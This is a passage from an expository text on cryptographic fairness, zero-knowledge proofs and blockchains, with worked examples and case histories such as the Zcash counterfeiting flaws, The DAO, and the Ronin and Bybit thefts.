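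4. Suppose that Alice sends this message. If she wants Bob to output a 0, she looks at her own fallback. If it is 0, she sends the message, which makes Bob's fallback more likely to match hers, and then quits. If it is 1, she quits without sending it. If she wants a 1, she does the reverse.
5. Add Bob's chance of outputting 0 under the plan for 0 to his chance of outputting 1 under the plan for 1. The total is 1 plus the jump in step 3. At least one of the plans must therefore succeed with a probability of at least 1/2 + 1/(8*r*).

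Cleve's full proof also covers protocols whose first fallbacks are biased. He lists 4*r* + 1 ways of quitting a protocol with *r* rounds and shows that, if honest participants always agree, the average bias across these strategies is at least 1/(8*r* + 2). At least one strategy must therefore achieve that much bias. With ten rounds, a cheat can shift the odds by at least 1.2 percentage points.

The cheater only has to run the honest program and decide when to stop, so stronger encryption would not prevent the cheating. Cleve extended the result to larger groups by dividing the participants into two camps and treating each camp as one participant, so a coin toss can be biased whenever half of the group may be dishonest.

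Cleve also described a protocol that limits the bias, in which the two people toss *r* coins and take the majority. A person who quits can spoil only one coin whose result they have seen, and a single coin decides the majority with a probability of roughly 1/√*r*. More than twenty years later, Moran and colleagues reduced the bias to about 1/(4*r*), within a factor of two of Cleve's limit. Their protocol secretly picks one round, and in every round each person has a fallback result to use if the other quits. These fallbacks are unrelated random bits before the picked round and the real result from then on, so a cheater has to guess which round was picked.

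Under Cleve's bound, even the best possible protocol needs about 125,000 rounds to bring the bias below one in a million. At a tenth of a second per round, one coin toss would take about three and a half hours.

### Exchanging signatures

Suppose Alice is selling her house to Bob and they want to exchange signatures on the contract by email. If Alice gets Bob's signature first, she can show it to another buyer and ask for more. According to *On Fairness in Secure Computation* (Gordon, 2010), Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi argued in 1980 that no protocol for two people can prevent this. As the messages go back and forth, one person must become able to produce the other's signature first, and that person can then stop sending messages.

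Cleve's theorem shows that two people can't toss a fair coin, which means they can't fairly exchange even one random bit each. If they could, they would be able to compare the bits and use the result as a fair coin.

### Ways round the theorem

Cleve's theorem rules out complete fairness for some computations, but others can still be completely fair. Gordon, working with Carmit Hazay, Jonathan Katz and Yehuda Lindell, found that this is true of Yao's millionaires' problem. Roughly, the protocol goes through the possible fortunes in order, and each millionaire learns the answer in the round that matches their own. If Alice has 5 million and Bob has 8 million, Alice learns in round 5 that Bob is richer, while Bob would have to wait until round 8. If Alice quits after round 5, Bob concludes that she has no more than 5 million, so he also knows that he is richer. If she really had 9 million,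 quitting then would have the same effect as claiming 5 million at the start, which no protocol can prevent.

The number of rounds grows with the number of possible fortunes. With ten million possible values and a tenth of a second per round, the comparison would take more than eleven days. Gordon also gives fair protocols for a majority vote among three people and for finding out whether anyone in a group holds a 1. Most tasks that people care about, including exchanging signatures, still cannot be done fairly.

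Partial fairness covers more functions. A protocol with this property behaves like a fair third party except with some probability 1/*p*, such as one in a thousand. Moran and colleagues report that Gordon and Katz achieved this for functions with few possible outputs, or with few possible inputs for at least one person, and showed that for some other functions the failure rate cannot be brought below one half. The definition also allows any kind of failure in those one-in-a-thousand cases, so a protocol that satisfies it might occasionally reveal someone's input, which ordinary protocols without fairness don't allow.

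Gradual release suits contracts better. Alice and Bob exchange encrypted signatures, then take turns revealing one bit of their decryption keys, each time with a proof that the bit is correct. Suppose Alice quits when she is missing 39 bits of Bob's key and he is missing 40 bits of hers. She has about 550 billion keys to try and he has 1.1 trillion, so both can find the other's key by brute force, but Alice needs only half the time.

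This works less well if one of them has much faster computers. If Alice's are a thousand times faster, a search that takes her a day would take Bob more than five years. According to Gordon, Dan Boneh and Moni Naor designed a version in 2000 in which running many processors at once doesn't speed up the search, though it depends on a further mathematical assumption. Such assumptions can fail, as happened when Johan Håstad and Adi Shamir disproved one that Blum's early protocol relied on.

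Gradual release avoids Cleve's theorem by giving up the fixed fallback. No rule for when Bob should start searching for the rest of the key can work. If he were to search only when 40 or fewer bits were missing, Alice could quit with 41 missing.

Deposits can also discourage people from quitting. Alice and Bob could each deposit £10,000 before the protocol starts, on the condition that anyone who receives the output and fails to pass on the last message by a deadline forfeits the deposit to the other. Alice will probably finish if she would gain only £4,000 by quitting, but if a rival buyer offers her £30,000 more for the house, she will quit and Bob will get £10,000 instead of the house. The deposit has to exceed the most that anyone could gain by quitting, which is hard to know in advance, and neither person can use the money in the meantime. An honest participant whose internet connection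 fails at the wrong moment may also lose the deposit. The arrangement still needs something, such as a bank or a blockchain, to hold the money and check whether the message arrived on time.

The last option is to keep a third party in reserve, as in Watanabe and Imai's auction protocol. Alice encrypts her signature so that only an arbiter can decrypt it, and sends it to Bob with a proof that it contains what she promised. Bob checks the proof and sends his own signature. Alice should then send hers unencrypted, in which case the arbiter never learns of the contract. If she doesn't, Bob sends the arbiter her encrypted signature and his own. The arbiter decrypts Alice's signature for Bob and forwards his to Alice, so Bob can't get her signature without giving his.

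This is efficient, but it brings the trusted third party back in a smaller role. Bob needs the arbiter to be available during a dispute, and Alice needs the arbiter not to secretly open her signature for Bob.

In *Fully-Secure MPC with Minimal Trust*, Ishai, Patra and colleagues studied how small this role can be. In their protocols, the participants call on the third party exactly once, whether or not there is a dispute. It does far less work than the full computation would take and doesn't learn the inputs, but the protocols need advanced forms of encryption. The third party must also keep what it sees private. The paper proves that fairness is again impossible for functions in general if the third party shares this information with a dishonest majority, even if it otherwise follows every instruction. Coin tossing is an exception, because the third party can toss the coin itself.

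### Counting participants who fail together

A corruption threshold is a number of dishonest participants, so its usefulness depends on how well participants can be counted. A person who joins under ten names counts as ten participants, which is one reason some blockchains count computing power instead. Even when every participant is a separate organisation, several may fail for the same reason.

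If each of three servers independently has a 1% chance of being compromised during an auction, the chance that an attacker controls at least two is about 0.03%. If there is also a 1% chance that a flaw in their shared software exposes every server at once, the total risk rises to about 1.03%. With nine servers and an attacker who needs five, the risk from separate failures falls to about one in 80 million, but the risk from the shared flaw is still 1%.

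The Danish auction had this weakness. Danisco and the farmers' association were unlikely to collude because they had opposing interests. But all three servers ran software from the same research project, so a mistake in it could have exposed the bids without any collusion. A Danish court might also have been able to order all three organisations to hand over their shares. Several keyholders for an AI model would have the same weakness if they all rented servers from one cloud company.

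Cryptographers can deal with this by replacing the threshold with an adversary structure, a list of all the groups of participants who might be dishonest at the same time. The rule "fewer than half" becomes the rule that no two groups on the list together include all the participants, and "fewer than a third" becomes the rule that no three groups together include them all. If the list contains every group up to a certain size, the new rules are the same as the old ones.

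Suppose one cloud company runs Servers 1, 2 and 3, while Servers 4, 5 and 6 have separate owners who would never work together. The list then has four groups: the company's three servers together, and each of the other servers alone. No three of these groups cover all six servers, so a protocol can give the strongest guarantee in the table even if the company corrupts all three of its servers. In effect, the company counts as one participant out of four. A limit based only on the number of dishonest servers would allow just one.

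If the owners of Servers 4 and 5 might collude, three groups of potential colluders together include every server, so the designer has to use a broadcast channel and accept a tiny chance of error. If one government could compel the owners of Servers 4, 5 and 6, two groups are enough to include every server, and honest participants can no longer be sure of both privacy and a result.

Real connections between servers overlap more than this. Server 1 may share its software with Server 2 and its owner with Server 3, so the designer can't merge servers into separate blocs. The protocols in *Efficient Multiparty Computations with Dishonest Minority* extend to general adversary structures, which list the groups of participants that could be dishonest together. But this list can grow exponentially with the number of participants, and some protocols become correspondingly less efficient. Whoever writes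 the list also needs to know who owns each server, who supplies its software and which governments can give its owner orders, and the participants have to trust that the list is complete.

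## How can someone prove a claim without revealing the evidence, and what must still be trusted?

When Alice sends Bob an encrypted signature that only an arbiter can open, she has to prove that it contains the signature she promised without showing him that signature. She can do this with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced these proofs in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1985). They have three properties:

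- Completeness: if the statement is true and both sides follow the protocol, the verifier accepts.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, the verifier accepts only with negligible probability, whatever the prover does.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true. Cryptographers again prove this by writing a simulator, which here fakes the conversation without knowing the secret.

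A small example shows how a conversation can convince Bob even if a program that doesn't know the secret could have faked it.

### Schnorr's protocol

Claus Schnorr's 1989 protocol lets Alice prove she knows the private key behind her public key. Suppose she and Bob calculate modulo 23. The powers of 2 then repeat every eleven steps, because 2¹¹ = 2,048 leaves a remainder of 1. Alice's private key is 7, and her public key is 13, the remainder when 2⁷ = 128 is divided by 23. Bob could find the private key by trying all eleven exponents, so real systems use numbers far too large for that.

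1. Alice picks a random number, say 4, and sends Bob the commitment 2⁴ = 16.
2. Bob sends a random challenge from 0 to 10, say 3.
3. Alice multiplies her secret by the challenge and adds her random number. This gives 4 + 3 × 7 = 25. Exponents repeat every eleven steps, so she sends the remainder modulo 11, which is 3.
4. Bob checks that 2³ equals 16 × 13³ modulo 23. The left side is 8. On the right, 13³ leaves 12, and 16 × 12 = 192 leaves 8.

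If Bob had instead sent a challenge of 5 after the same commitment, Alice's correct response would have been 4 + 5 × 7 = 39, or 6 modulo 11. The two responses differ by 3 and the two challenges by 2, so twice the secret must equal 3 modulo 11, which makes the secret 7. Anyone who can answer two challenges for the same commitment can therefore calculate the secret. Someone who can't calculate it can prepare for only one challenge, and Bob has a one in eleven chance of choosing that one. With 2¹²⁸ possible challenges, the chance is negligible. Alice also needs a new random number each time, because if she reused 4, Bob could do the same subtraction and learn her secret.

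To fake a conversation, a simulator chooses the challenge and response first, then works out a commitment that fits them. Suppose it picks a challenge of 2 and a response of 5. It needs a commitment that, when multiplied by 13², leaves the same remainder as 2⁵ after division by 23. Since 2⁵ leaves 9 and 13² leaves 8, a commitment of 4 works, because 4 × 8 = 32 also leaves 9. The conversation 4, 2, 5 therefore passes Bob's check. If the simulator picks its challenges and responses at random, its fake conversations have the same distribution as real ones with random challenges, so Bob learns nothing from a real conversation that he could not have made up himself.

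Bob is convinced because he saw Alice's commitment before he chose the challenge. A recording would not convince Carol, since Alice and Bob could have faked it together. The simulation also assumes that Bob chooses his challenge at random. To prevent him from calculating it from Alice's commitment, the designer can make him commit to a challenge before she sends anything.

### From one secret to a whole program

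Other proof systems can handle any computation. *SoK* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual statement as "I know a private input that makes this program produce this output." To prove it, a developer first turns the program into equations modulo a large prime.

Suppose a firm has committed to a bid and wants to prove that it is a whole number below 8. Modular arithmetic has no direct way to write "less than", so the developer splits the bid into three binary digits *a*, *b* and *c* and requires that

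bid = *a* + 2*b* + 4*c*, *a*(*a* − 1) = 0, *b*(*b* − 1) = 0, *c*(*c* − 1) = 0.

The last three equations force each digit to be 0 or 1. For a bid of 5, the firm fills in 1, 0 and 1. One or more other equations have to link the bid to the firm's commitment.

A long program may need millions of equations and intermediate values, and the prover commits to all the values. If the verifier opened only a few entries in a Merkle tree, it would probably miss a single false value. The prover therefore treats the values as points on a curve, as in Shamir secret sharing, and commits to many more points on the same curve. Two different curves of degree *d* meet in at most *d* places, so changing one value changes the curve almost everywhere. A few random checks will then probably reveal the difference.

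### Checking a sum without adding it up

Many equations can be combined into a claim about one very long sum. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) note in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that each entry in a matrix product, the main operation in a neural network, is also a sum of this kind. The sumcheck protocol lets a verifier check such a sum without adding up all its terms.

Take the formula *f*(*x*, *y*) = 3 + 2*x* + *y* + 4*xy*, modulo 101. When *x* and *y* can each be 0 or 1, its four values are 3, 4, 5 and 10. Alice claims that they add up to 22.

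1. Alice adds up the two values of *y* but leaves *x* open, which gives the line 7 + 8*x*. Bob checks that its heights at 0 and 1 add up to 22. They are 7 and 15. He then picks a random *x*, say 10, where the line's height is 87.
2. Alice now has to show that *f*(10, 0) + *f*(10, 1) = 87. She sends the line 23 + 41*y*. Bob checks that 23 + 64 = 87 and picks a random *y*, say 2. The height there is 105, or 4 modulo 101.
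3. Bob calculates *f*(10, 2) himself. It is 3 + 20 + 2 + 80 = 105, which also leaves 4, so he accepts.

If Alice claims 23 instead, she has to send a different first line, because the true line's heights add up to 22. Two different lines meet at most once, so hers will probably be wrong at the *x* that Bob picks. If it is, she has to defend another false sum in the next round. Her chance of escaping detection is at most 2 in 101, and a larger prime makes it negligible.

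Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 2³⁰ terms, about a billion, takes 30 rounds. In a real proof, the formula usually depends on values that the prover has committed to. At the end, the prover opens the commitment at the random point, so the verifier doesn't have to see or process all the data. Sumcheck alone is not zero knowledge, since Bob learns from Alice's first line that two of the values add up to 7. Designers hide such partial results with random masks.

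### Replacing the verifier's questions with a hash

So far, Alice has to repeat the proof for every verifier. In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir found a way to avoid this. Alice calculates each challenge herself by hashing the statement and everything she has already sent. She can't choose the challenge first, as the simulator does, because changing the commitment changes the hash unpredictably. Anyone can later recompute the hashes and check the proof, so Carol no longer has to wonder whether Alice and Bob invented the conversation.

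A cheat can try different commitments in private until the hash produces a challenge they can answer. This takes about eleven attempts if there are eleven possible challenges, but is infeasible if there are 2¹²⁸. The hash's input must also include the whole statement being proved. If it left out Alice's public key, a cheat could choose a commitment and a response first, then calculate a public key that made the check succeed, without knowing the matching private key. Chaliasos and colleagues describe a family of such mistakes, known as Frozen Heart, which they trace to incomplete descriptions in the original papers.

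Cryptographers call a short proof of this kind a SNARK, for "succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge". According to Xia and colleagues, anyone can check a proof about an AI computation in milliseconds to seconds, but producing the proof takes far longer than running the computation.

### The setup secret

Many of the shortest proofs rely on a trusted setup. Roughly, someone picks one random point at which all future proofs will be checked, and publishes it in a disguised form that provers can calculate with but cannot read. Anyone who knows the point can forge proofs.

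In the sumcheck example, if Alice knew in advance that Bob would pick *x* = 10, she could claim a false total of 23 and send the line 66 + 93*x*. Its heights at 0 and 1 are 66 and 159, which add up to 225, or 23 modulo 101. At *x* = 10 its height is 87, the same as the true line's, so Alice could answer honestly from then on and Bob would accept the false total.

Zcash, a cryptocurrency launched in October 2016, depended on such a setup. It lets users hide the sender, recipient and amount of a payment, and each hidden payment carries a zero-knowledge proof that it spends real coins and creates no new ones. Anyone who knew the setup secret could have created unlimited coins. The developers had six people generate the setup together using multiparty computation. Each person contributed a random number and was supposed to destroy it. An attacker would need all six numbers, so one honest participant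 with an uncompromised computer was enough to keep the secret safe.

The ceremony stays secure even if five of the six participants are dishonest, which is a very high corruption threshold. Fairness is also less of a concern than in a coin toss or an exchange of contracts, because if someone quits, the others can start again. But nobody can check that a participant has destroyed their number, so users have to trust that at least one did. Zcash held another ceremony, with dozens of participants, for an upgrade in 2018.

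Some newer proof systems have no setup secret. Chaliasos and colleagues note that proofs in these systems take longer to check as the computation grows, while proofs in some systems with a trusted setup take the same time to check however large the computation is.

### The Zcash counterfeiting flaw

A small mathematical mistake could have let an attacker forge Zcash coins even if all six participants in the first ceremony were honest. Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company that developed Zcash, noticed the mistake on 1 March 2018, as Hackett reported in *Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed ‘Infinite Counterfeit’ Cryptocurrency* (2019).

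In its own account, Electric Coin Company (2019) traces the mistake to a 2014 paper describing the proof system that Zcash used. The paper's setup procedure produced extra values that honest provers did not need. A dishonest prover could use them to get around a consistency check and turn a proof of one statement into a valid-looking proof of another. Zcash's software left these values out of the files it distributed to users, but they appeared in the ceremony's transcript, which the company had put online.

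The mistake had gone unnoticed for about four years, though many experts had studied the system. In 2015, Bryan Parno of Microsoft Research had found a different error in the same paper and pointed out that the system had no security proof of its own. Its designers had relied mainly on the proof for a similar, older system. The company's cryptographers later tried to write a proof for it, but they also missed the flaw.

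Gabizon told three colleagues. They took the transcript offline, pretended that someone had deleted it by accident, and hid the repair in an upgrade planned for 28 October 2018. Until then, anyone who had already downloaded the transcript and understood the flaw could have forged coins. The company disclosed the flaw on 5 February 2019. Secrecy was probably sensible, but for almost eight months the users of a system meant to reduce trust had to rely on four people to keep the flaw secret and not exploit it.

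The company could not rule out past forgeries by inspecting the hidden transactions. A forged proof would have passed the same check as a real one, and the transactions did not show how many coins anyone had. The only relevant public figures were the amounts that entered and left the pool of hidden coins.

Suppose honest users deposit 100 coins, and a counterfeiter creates another 30 and withdraws them. The pool's public balance falls to 70, just as it would after an ordinary withdrawal. The fraud becomes visible only when the honest users try to withdraw more than 70, which may never happen if enough of them have lost their keys.

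The company found no other traces of an attack, and it argued that very few people had the skill to carry one out. This makes counterfeiting unlikely but not impossible. The Block's *Zcash's major network upgrade NU7 goes live on mainnet* (2026) reports that about 12,224 coins were still in the old pool when an upgrade made them unspendable in November 2026. Nobody can tell from that balance whether their owners had exactly that many coins or more, so the withdrawals will never show whether anyone counterfeited coins.

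### Mistakes in the equations

Even if the proof system is sound, the developer may write the wrong equations. If the developer of the bid proof above forgot the equation *c*(*c* − 1) = 0, a firm could set *a* and *b* to 0 and *c* to 25, and "prove" that a bid of 100 was below 8. An honest firm wouldn't notice the mistake, because its own proofs would still work.

Overly permissive equations were by far the most common mistake that Chaliasos and colleagues found. They collected 141 flaws reported between 2018 and 2024, mostly by security auditors. Of these, 99 were in the equations, and 95 of those made the equations too permissive. Of all 141 flaws, 124 could let someone prove a false statement, and only three could reveal private information. These figures don't show how often proof systems fail in use, because they depend on which projects hired auditors and what the auditors looked for.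 The researchers knew of no publicly disclosed malicious attack, but noted that attacks on private systems can be hard to detect.

Zcash had another flaw of this type in Orchard, a newer pool of hidden coins that opened in May 2022. Crypto Valley Journal's *Zcash Orchard fix closes double-spending vulnerability* (2026) notes that Orchard's proof system has no trusted setup, so no setup secret could leak. The flaw was in a set of equations for a multiplication that reused the same starting value in many steps. *Orchard Vulnerability Successfully Remediated* explains that the equations required the copies of this value to match each other, but did not require them to match the original. So a dishonest prover could substitute a different value in those steps.

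Taylor Hornby, a security researcher hired to look for such problems, found the flaw on 29 May 2026 with help from Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model, released the day before. *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026) reports that he wrote a working attack and used it to create unlimited counterfeit coins on a private test network. Josh Swihart, whose company led the repair, called it "a flaw in the handwritten rules, not in the underlying cryptography", according to Bitcoinist's *Zcash Bug Could Have Minted Unlimited ZEC Undetected* (2026). The distinction makes little difference to users, since a forged payment would have been accepted either way.

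The developers first announced that the total supply of coins was safe. Wilcox and colleagues also thought earlier counterfeiting unlikely, but wrote that cryptography alone could not establish whether it had happened. Schneier (2026), in *Critical Zcash Vulnerability Found and Fixed*, considered this kind of fragility a fundamental problem with blockchains.

Wilcox and colleagues proposed a new pool, with a public count of every coin that leaves Orchard. As 林田 reports in *ジーキャッシュ(ZEC)、28日にIronwoodアップグレード実施*, Zcash opened such a pool on 28 July 2026. Because of the count, no more coins can leave Orchard than entered it, which protects the total supply. But a reader replying to the proposal pointed out that a counterfeiter could move fake coins out before the real owners moved theirs, and the last owners to leave would then bear the loss.

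### Mistakes in the software

Software can also accept forged proofs because it never checks them. From July 2020, a widely used Zcash program did not check the proofs for payments from the oldest pool when it processed new blocks of transactions. The researcher Alex Sol discovered this in March 2026, again with the help of AI, according to TokenPost's *Zcash Patches Critical Vulnerability That Could Have Drained $6.5M From Shielded Pool*. Wilcox, Hopwood and colleagues (2026) state in *Security Disclosure* that nobody exploited the error and that it put only this pool, which held about 25,000 coins, at risk.

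Most users rely on experts to find such mistakes. After the Orchard flaw, zkSecurity (2026) had two consultants review the equations and related code for one week. Developers can also use formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that the equations match a written specification. Formal verification can rule out many mistakes that reviewers might miss, but someone still has to write a correct specification.

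### Where the inputs come from

Like multiparty computation, a zero-knowledge proof works just as well on false inputs. If a firm commits to its payroll and proves that the average salary is above £40,000, it could still have invented fifty highly paid employees.

Even if the figures were signed, the verifier would still have to trust whoever signed them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about data from websites. A system can show that a weather report came from a particular site, but not that it really rained in New York. The statement may also be the wrong one to prove, since the verifier could learn little from the average pay about whether the firm pays its cleaners fairly.

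Zero-knowledge proofs can make false inputs harder to notice. An auditor reading a payroll might see that fifty employees share one address and ask why, but a proof about the average salary would hide the addresses.

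## What does a blockchain remove, and where does trust return?

A digital signature shows that Alice agreed to pay Bob, but not that she hasn't already given the same money to Carol. Cryptographers call this the double-spending problem. A bank solves it by keeping the accounts, accepting whichever payment arrives first and rejecting the other. Its customers have to trust the bank not to favour one payee, freeze an account or alter the books.

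In *Bitcoin* (2008), an unidentified writer using the name Satoshi Nakamoto proposed a way to keep such accounts without a bank. Nakamoto reasoned that Bob can be sure no earlier payment exists only if he knows about all payments. Bitcoin users therefore announce every payment publicly, and their computers agree on a single order. The computers store the payments in a blockchain, a list of blocks that each contain the hash of the block before. If someone changes an old payment, its block's hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in the next block.

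### Agreeing on the order

The computers can't simply vote on the order, because one person could join under thousands of addresses. Bitcoin makes voting expensive instead:

1. Alice signs a payment to Bob and announces it.
2. Computers called miners check her signature, check that she hasn't already spent the money, and add the payment to the block they are working on.
3. Each miner looks for a number that, when hashed with the rest of its block, gives a hash starting with many zeros. The only known method is to try one number after another. This is the proof of work.
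4. The miner that succeeds sends its block to the others. They check it and start on the next block, which includes its hash.
5. If two miners succeed at almost the same time, the others work on whichever block reached them first. When one branch gets longer, everyone switches to it.

Miners together make about 920 quintillion attempts per second, according to Asianet Newsable's *Bitcoin Mining Faces A Shakeout*. A block appears every ten minutes on average, so each one takes about 5.5 × 10²³ attempts, enough to find a hash that starts with about 79 binary zeros. Anyone can check the result by computing one hash. If blocks appear too quickly, the software makes the puzzle harder.

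Miners sometimes lose valid blocks under the last rule. TokenPost's *Bitcoin Mining Concentration Triggers Rare 2-Block Chain Reorganization* reports that Foundry, a pool that coordinates many miners' machines, produced seven blocks in a row, and two blocks from rival pools dropped out of the chain. A pool with 30% of the computing power would produce seven in a row about eight times a year by luck, so this isn't evidence of cheating.

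The successful miner receives new bitcoins and any fees users attached to their payments. The number of new bitcoins halves roughly every four years and has been 3.125 since April 2024 (Congressional Research Service, *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector*, 2026). Nakamoto argued that even someone with more computing power than everyone else combined would earn more by collecting rewards than by cheating. This argument may hold for a thief who wants bitcoins to keep their value, but it doesn't apply to a government that wants to destroy the currency.

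### How long should Bob wait?

Suppose Alice pays Bob for a car and secretly mines another branch in which she sends the same coins to herself. If her branch becomes longer than the public one, everyone switches to it, and Bob loses both the car and the money.

Bob can protect himself by waiting for more blocks before he hands over the keys. If Alice has 10% of the computing power, the honest miners are nine times as likely to find the next block. Her chance of catching up from one block behind is 1/9, and from five blocks behind it is (1/9)⁵, or 1 in 59,049. But she also mines while Bob waits. By the time the honest miners have added five blocks, she has found 0.56 blocks on average. There is a 57% chance that she has found none and is five behind, a 32% chance that she has found one and is four behind, and so on. Nakamoto multiplied the probability of each case by her chance of catching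 up from there, then added the results to get a total chance of about 0.09%.

The same calculation shows how long Bob has to wait to keep Alice's chance below 0.1%:

| Alice's share of the computing power | Further blocks needed | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 50 minutes |
| 20% | 11 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| 30% | 24 | 4 hours |
| 40% | 89 | 15 hours |
| 45% | 340 | 2.4 days |
| 50% or more | No number is enough | |

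Nakamoto assumed for simplicity that the honest miners take exactly the average time. If they happen to be slower, Alice has longer to work. Allowing for this, her chance of success with 10% of the computing power is about 0.18% after five blocks, so Bob should wait for six.

With 60% of the computing power, Alice can take back her own recent payments and keep other people's payments out of the chain. She can't forge Carol's signature to spend Carol's coins, and other users would reject a block that gave her more new coins than the rules allow. The Congressional Research Service therefore overstates the danger when it describes an attacker with a majority of the computing power as able to decide which accounts hold how much.

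### Electricity or collateral

Bitcoin is secure only while an attack costs a lot, so honest miners have to spend a lot too. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* put their electricity use at 138 terawatt-hours a year in June 2024, about 0.54% of the world's total. The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* (2026) reports a preliminary Cambridge figure of about 190 for December 2025, but this relies on a survey covering little more than half of the network's computing power. Cambridge also publishes a daily estimate, which 21shares' *Myth* gives as about 151. Some of the difference may reflect a real change in electricity use, since several mining companies have recently moved into AI.

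Miners receive about 164,000 new bitcoins a year, worth about $9.6 billion at the end-of-June 2026 price of $58,400. Nakamoto expected fees to replace these coins eventually, but fees still make up about 0.8% of miners' income, according to Hashrate Index's *Top Bitcoin Mining Pools*. Unless the price or the fees rise, each halving of the new coins will leave miners with less to spend on computing power and make an attack cheaper.

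Proof of stake replaces the electricity with collateral. Participants called validators lock up coins, and the software randomly picks one to propose each block, with odds proportional to stake. The others vote on the block, and a validator that signs two conflicting blocks loses part of its stake. Ethereum, the second-largest blockchain, switched to this method in September 2022. It now uses 7.87 gigawatt-hours a year, over 99.9% less than before, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New report maps Ethereum’s climate footprint with new precision* (2026). Bitcoin uses roughly 20,000 times as much.

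The owners of the collateral bear a different cost, because they can't use the money elsewhere while it is locked up. The Defiant's *Ethereum Staking Breaks New Highs as Price Slumps* reports that they had locked up 36.9 million ether, about 30% of all ether, in February 2026. A block becomes final once validators with two thirds of the stake have voted for it. Anyone with more than a third can therefore stop blocks from becoming final, which is the familiar one-third threshold applied to coins instead of participants.

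### The DAO

Ethereum also runs programs that hold money and pay it out according to their code. One of these, The DAO, was an investment fund whose investors would vote on which projects to support. It raised an estimated $150 million in 2016, according to the National Law Review. On 17 June that year, before the fund had supported any projects, someone exploited a flaw in the code and moved about 3.6 million ether, nearly a third of the fund, into a separate account. BitMEX's *Revisiting “The DAO”* describes how a group of friendly hackers then used the same flaw to move most of the rest to safety.

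The fund's terms gave the code precedence over any description of it, so the attacker could argue that he had broken no rule. No bank could cancel the transfer, but the code kept the money locked for several weeks, which left time to change the ledger. Wilcke (2016) wrote in *To fork or not to fork*, a post on the Ethereum Foundation's blog, that no single entity, including the foundation, could decide whether to make the change. The developers released software containing the change, which took effect on 20 July and moved about 12 million ether to a program from which investors could reclaim it. Ethereum's co-founder Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that about 85% of miners adopted the change.

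Critics objected that some influential supporters of the change had invested in The DAO, as Fortune (2016) reported. Some dissenters kept running the old ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, where the attacker still had the coins.

The outcome was arguably fair, since a court might well have ordered the money returned too. But a court has rules about who decides and must exclude judges with a stake in the case. Ethereum's users had to rely on developers and miners to decide when to override the blockchain's rules, with no procedure agreed beforehand.

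### Keys and screens

A bridge lets people use coins from one blockchain on another. It holds the original coins and issues substitutes, so someone has to decide when to release the originals. The Ronin bridge, which served players of the online game Axie Infinity, released coins when five of its nine validators signed. Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, controlled four of the validators.

On 23 March 2022, an attacker who had compromised a Sky Mavis employee used those four keys and a fifth, belonging to an organisation called Axie DAO, to take 173,600 ether and 25.5 million dollar-backed coins. Ronin's *Back to Building* reports that Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals and didn't discover the theft for six days. According to Blockworks' *Sky Mavis’ Ronin Network Bridge Exploited for Over $625M*, the company found out only when a user tried to withdraw 5,000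 ether and couldn't.

The bridge was designed to stay secure even if four of its nine validators were dishonest. But Axie DAO had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf for a few weeks in late 2021, and nobody revoked the permission when that period ended. The attacker could therefore get all five required signatures by breaking into Sky Mavis alone.

Requiring more keyholders to approve a transfer doesn't help if they all see the same false information. On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, and the FBI (2025) attributed the theft to North Korea. Several people at Bybit had to approve each transfer from the affected wallet. Their screens showed a routine transfer between two of Bybit's own wallets, but the transaction they signed gave the thieves control of the money. Investigators hired by Bybit traced the deception to the web page of Safe,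 an outside company whose software displayed the transactions. The signers had kept their keys secure, but they also needed an accurate display to know what they were signing.

The $1.5 billion theft from Bybit was the largest cryptocurrency theft ever, according to NK News' *US confirms North Korea behind record-breaking $1.5B crypto heist from Bybit* (2025). Ethereum's developers did not reverse it, although the loss was far greater than in The DAO. The thieves quickly spread the money over thousands of addresses and several blockchains, so changing the ledger would also have undone honest people's trades. Instead, the FBI asked exchanges and other companies to block the stolen coins. The ledger had recorded the theft as a valid transfer, so customers depended on the company's finances to protect them. They apparently suffered no harm, according to the law firm Paul Hastings' *The Bybit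 Hack of 2025* (2025).

### Facts from outside the chain

Suppose a farmer buys drought insurance from a program on a blockchain that pays if less than 20 millimetres of rain falls in June. The program can't measure rainfall itself, so it needs an oracle, a service that reports outside facts to it. If the oracle reports 15 millimetres, the program pays, even if the report is wrong. The farmer and the insurer therefore have to trust the oracle's operator instead of a claims adjuster.

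They could use nine oracles and take the middle value, so that an attacker would have to control five of them to choose the result. This works badly if all nine copy the same weather website.

A lending program can make a bad loan even when its price data is accurate. In October 2022, a trader on Mango Markets, a lending program on the Solana blockchain, drove up the price of a rarely traded token within minutes. The oracles correctly reported the price people were paying, so the program valued the trader's holdings at the inflated price and let him borrow about $110 million of other people's deposits. A human lender would probably have asked why the price had just jumped.

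### Who runs the ledger

Most miners join pools to share rewards and get a steadier income. A pool's operator usually decides which payments go into its blocks. In one week around the start of October 2026, Foundry produced 26.6% of Bitcoin's blocks, AntPool 21.0% and F2Pool 16.4%, according to Hashrate Index. These three operators could therefore have controlled a majority of blocks. In May 2017, the two largest pools together had less than 30%, according to Spark's *Bitcoin Hashrate Distribution* (2026).

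In *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025*, b10c (2025) reports that Foundry had about 30% of Bitcoin's mining power at one point that year, and suspects that some smaller pools work for larger ones. According to Nakamoto's table, Bob would need to wait about four hours to protect himself from a pool of that size. The pool's members own the machines and can move to another pool if the operator cheats, but they have to notice the cheating first.

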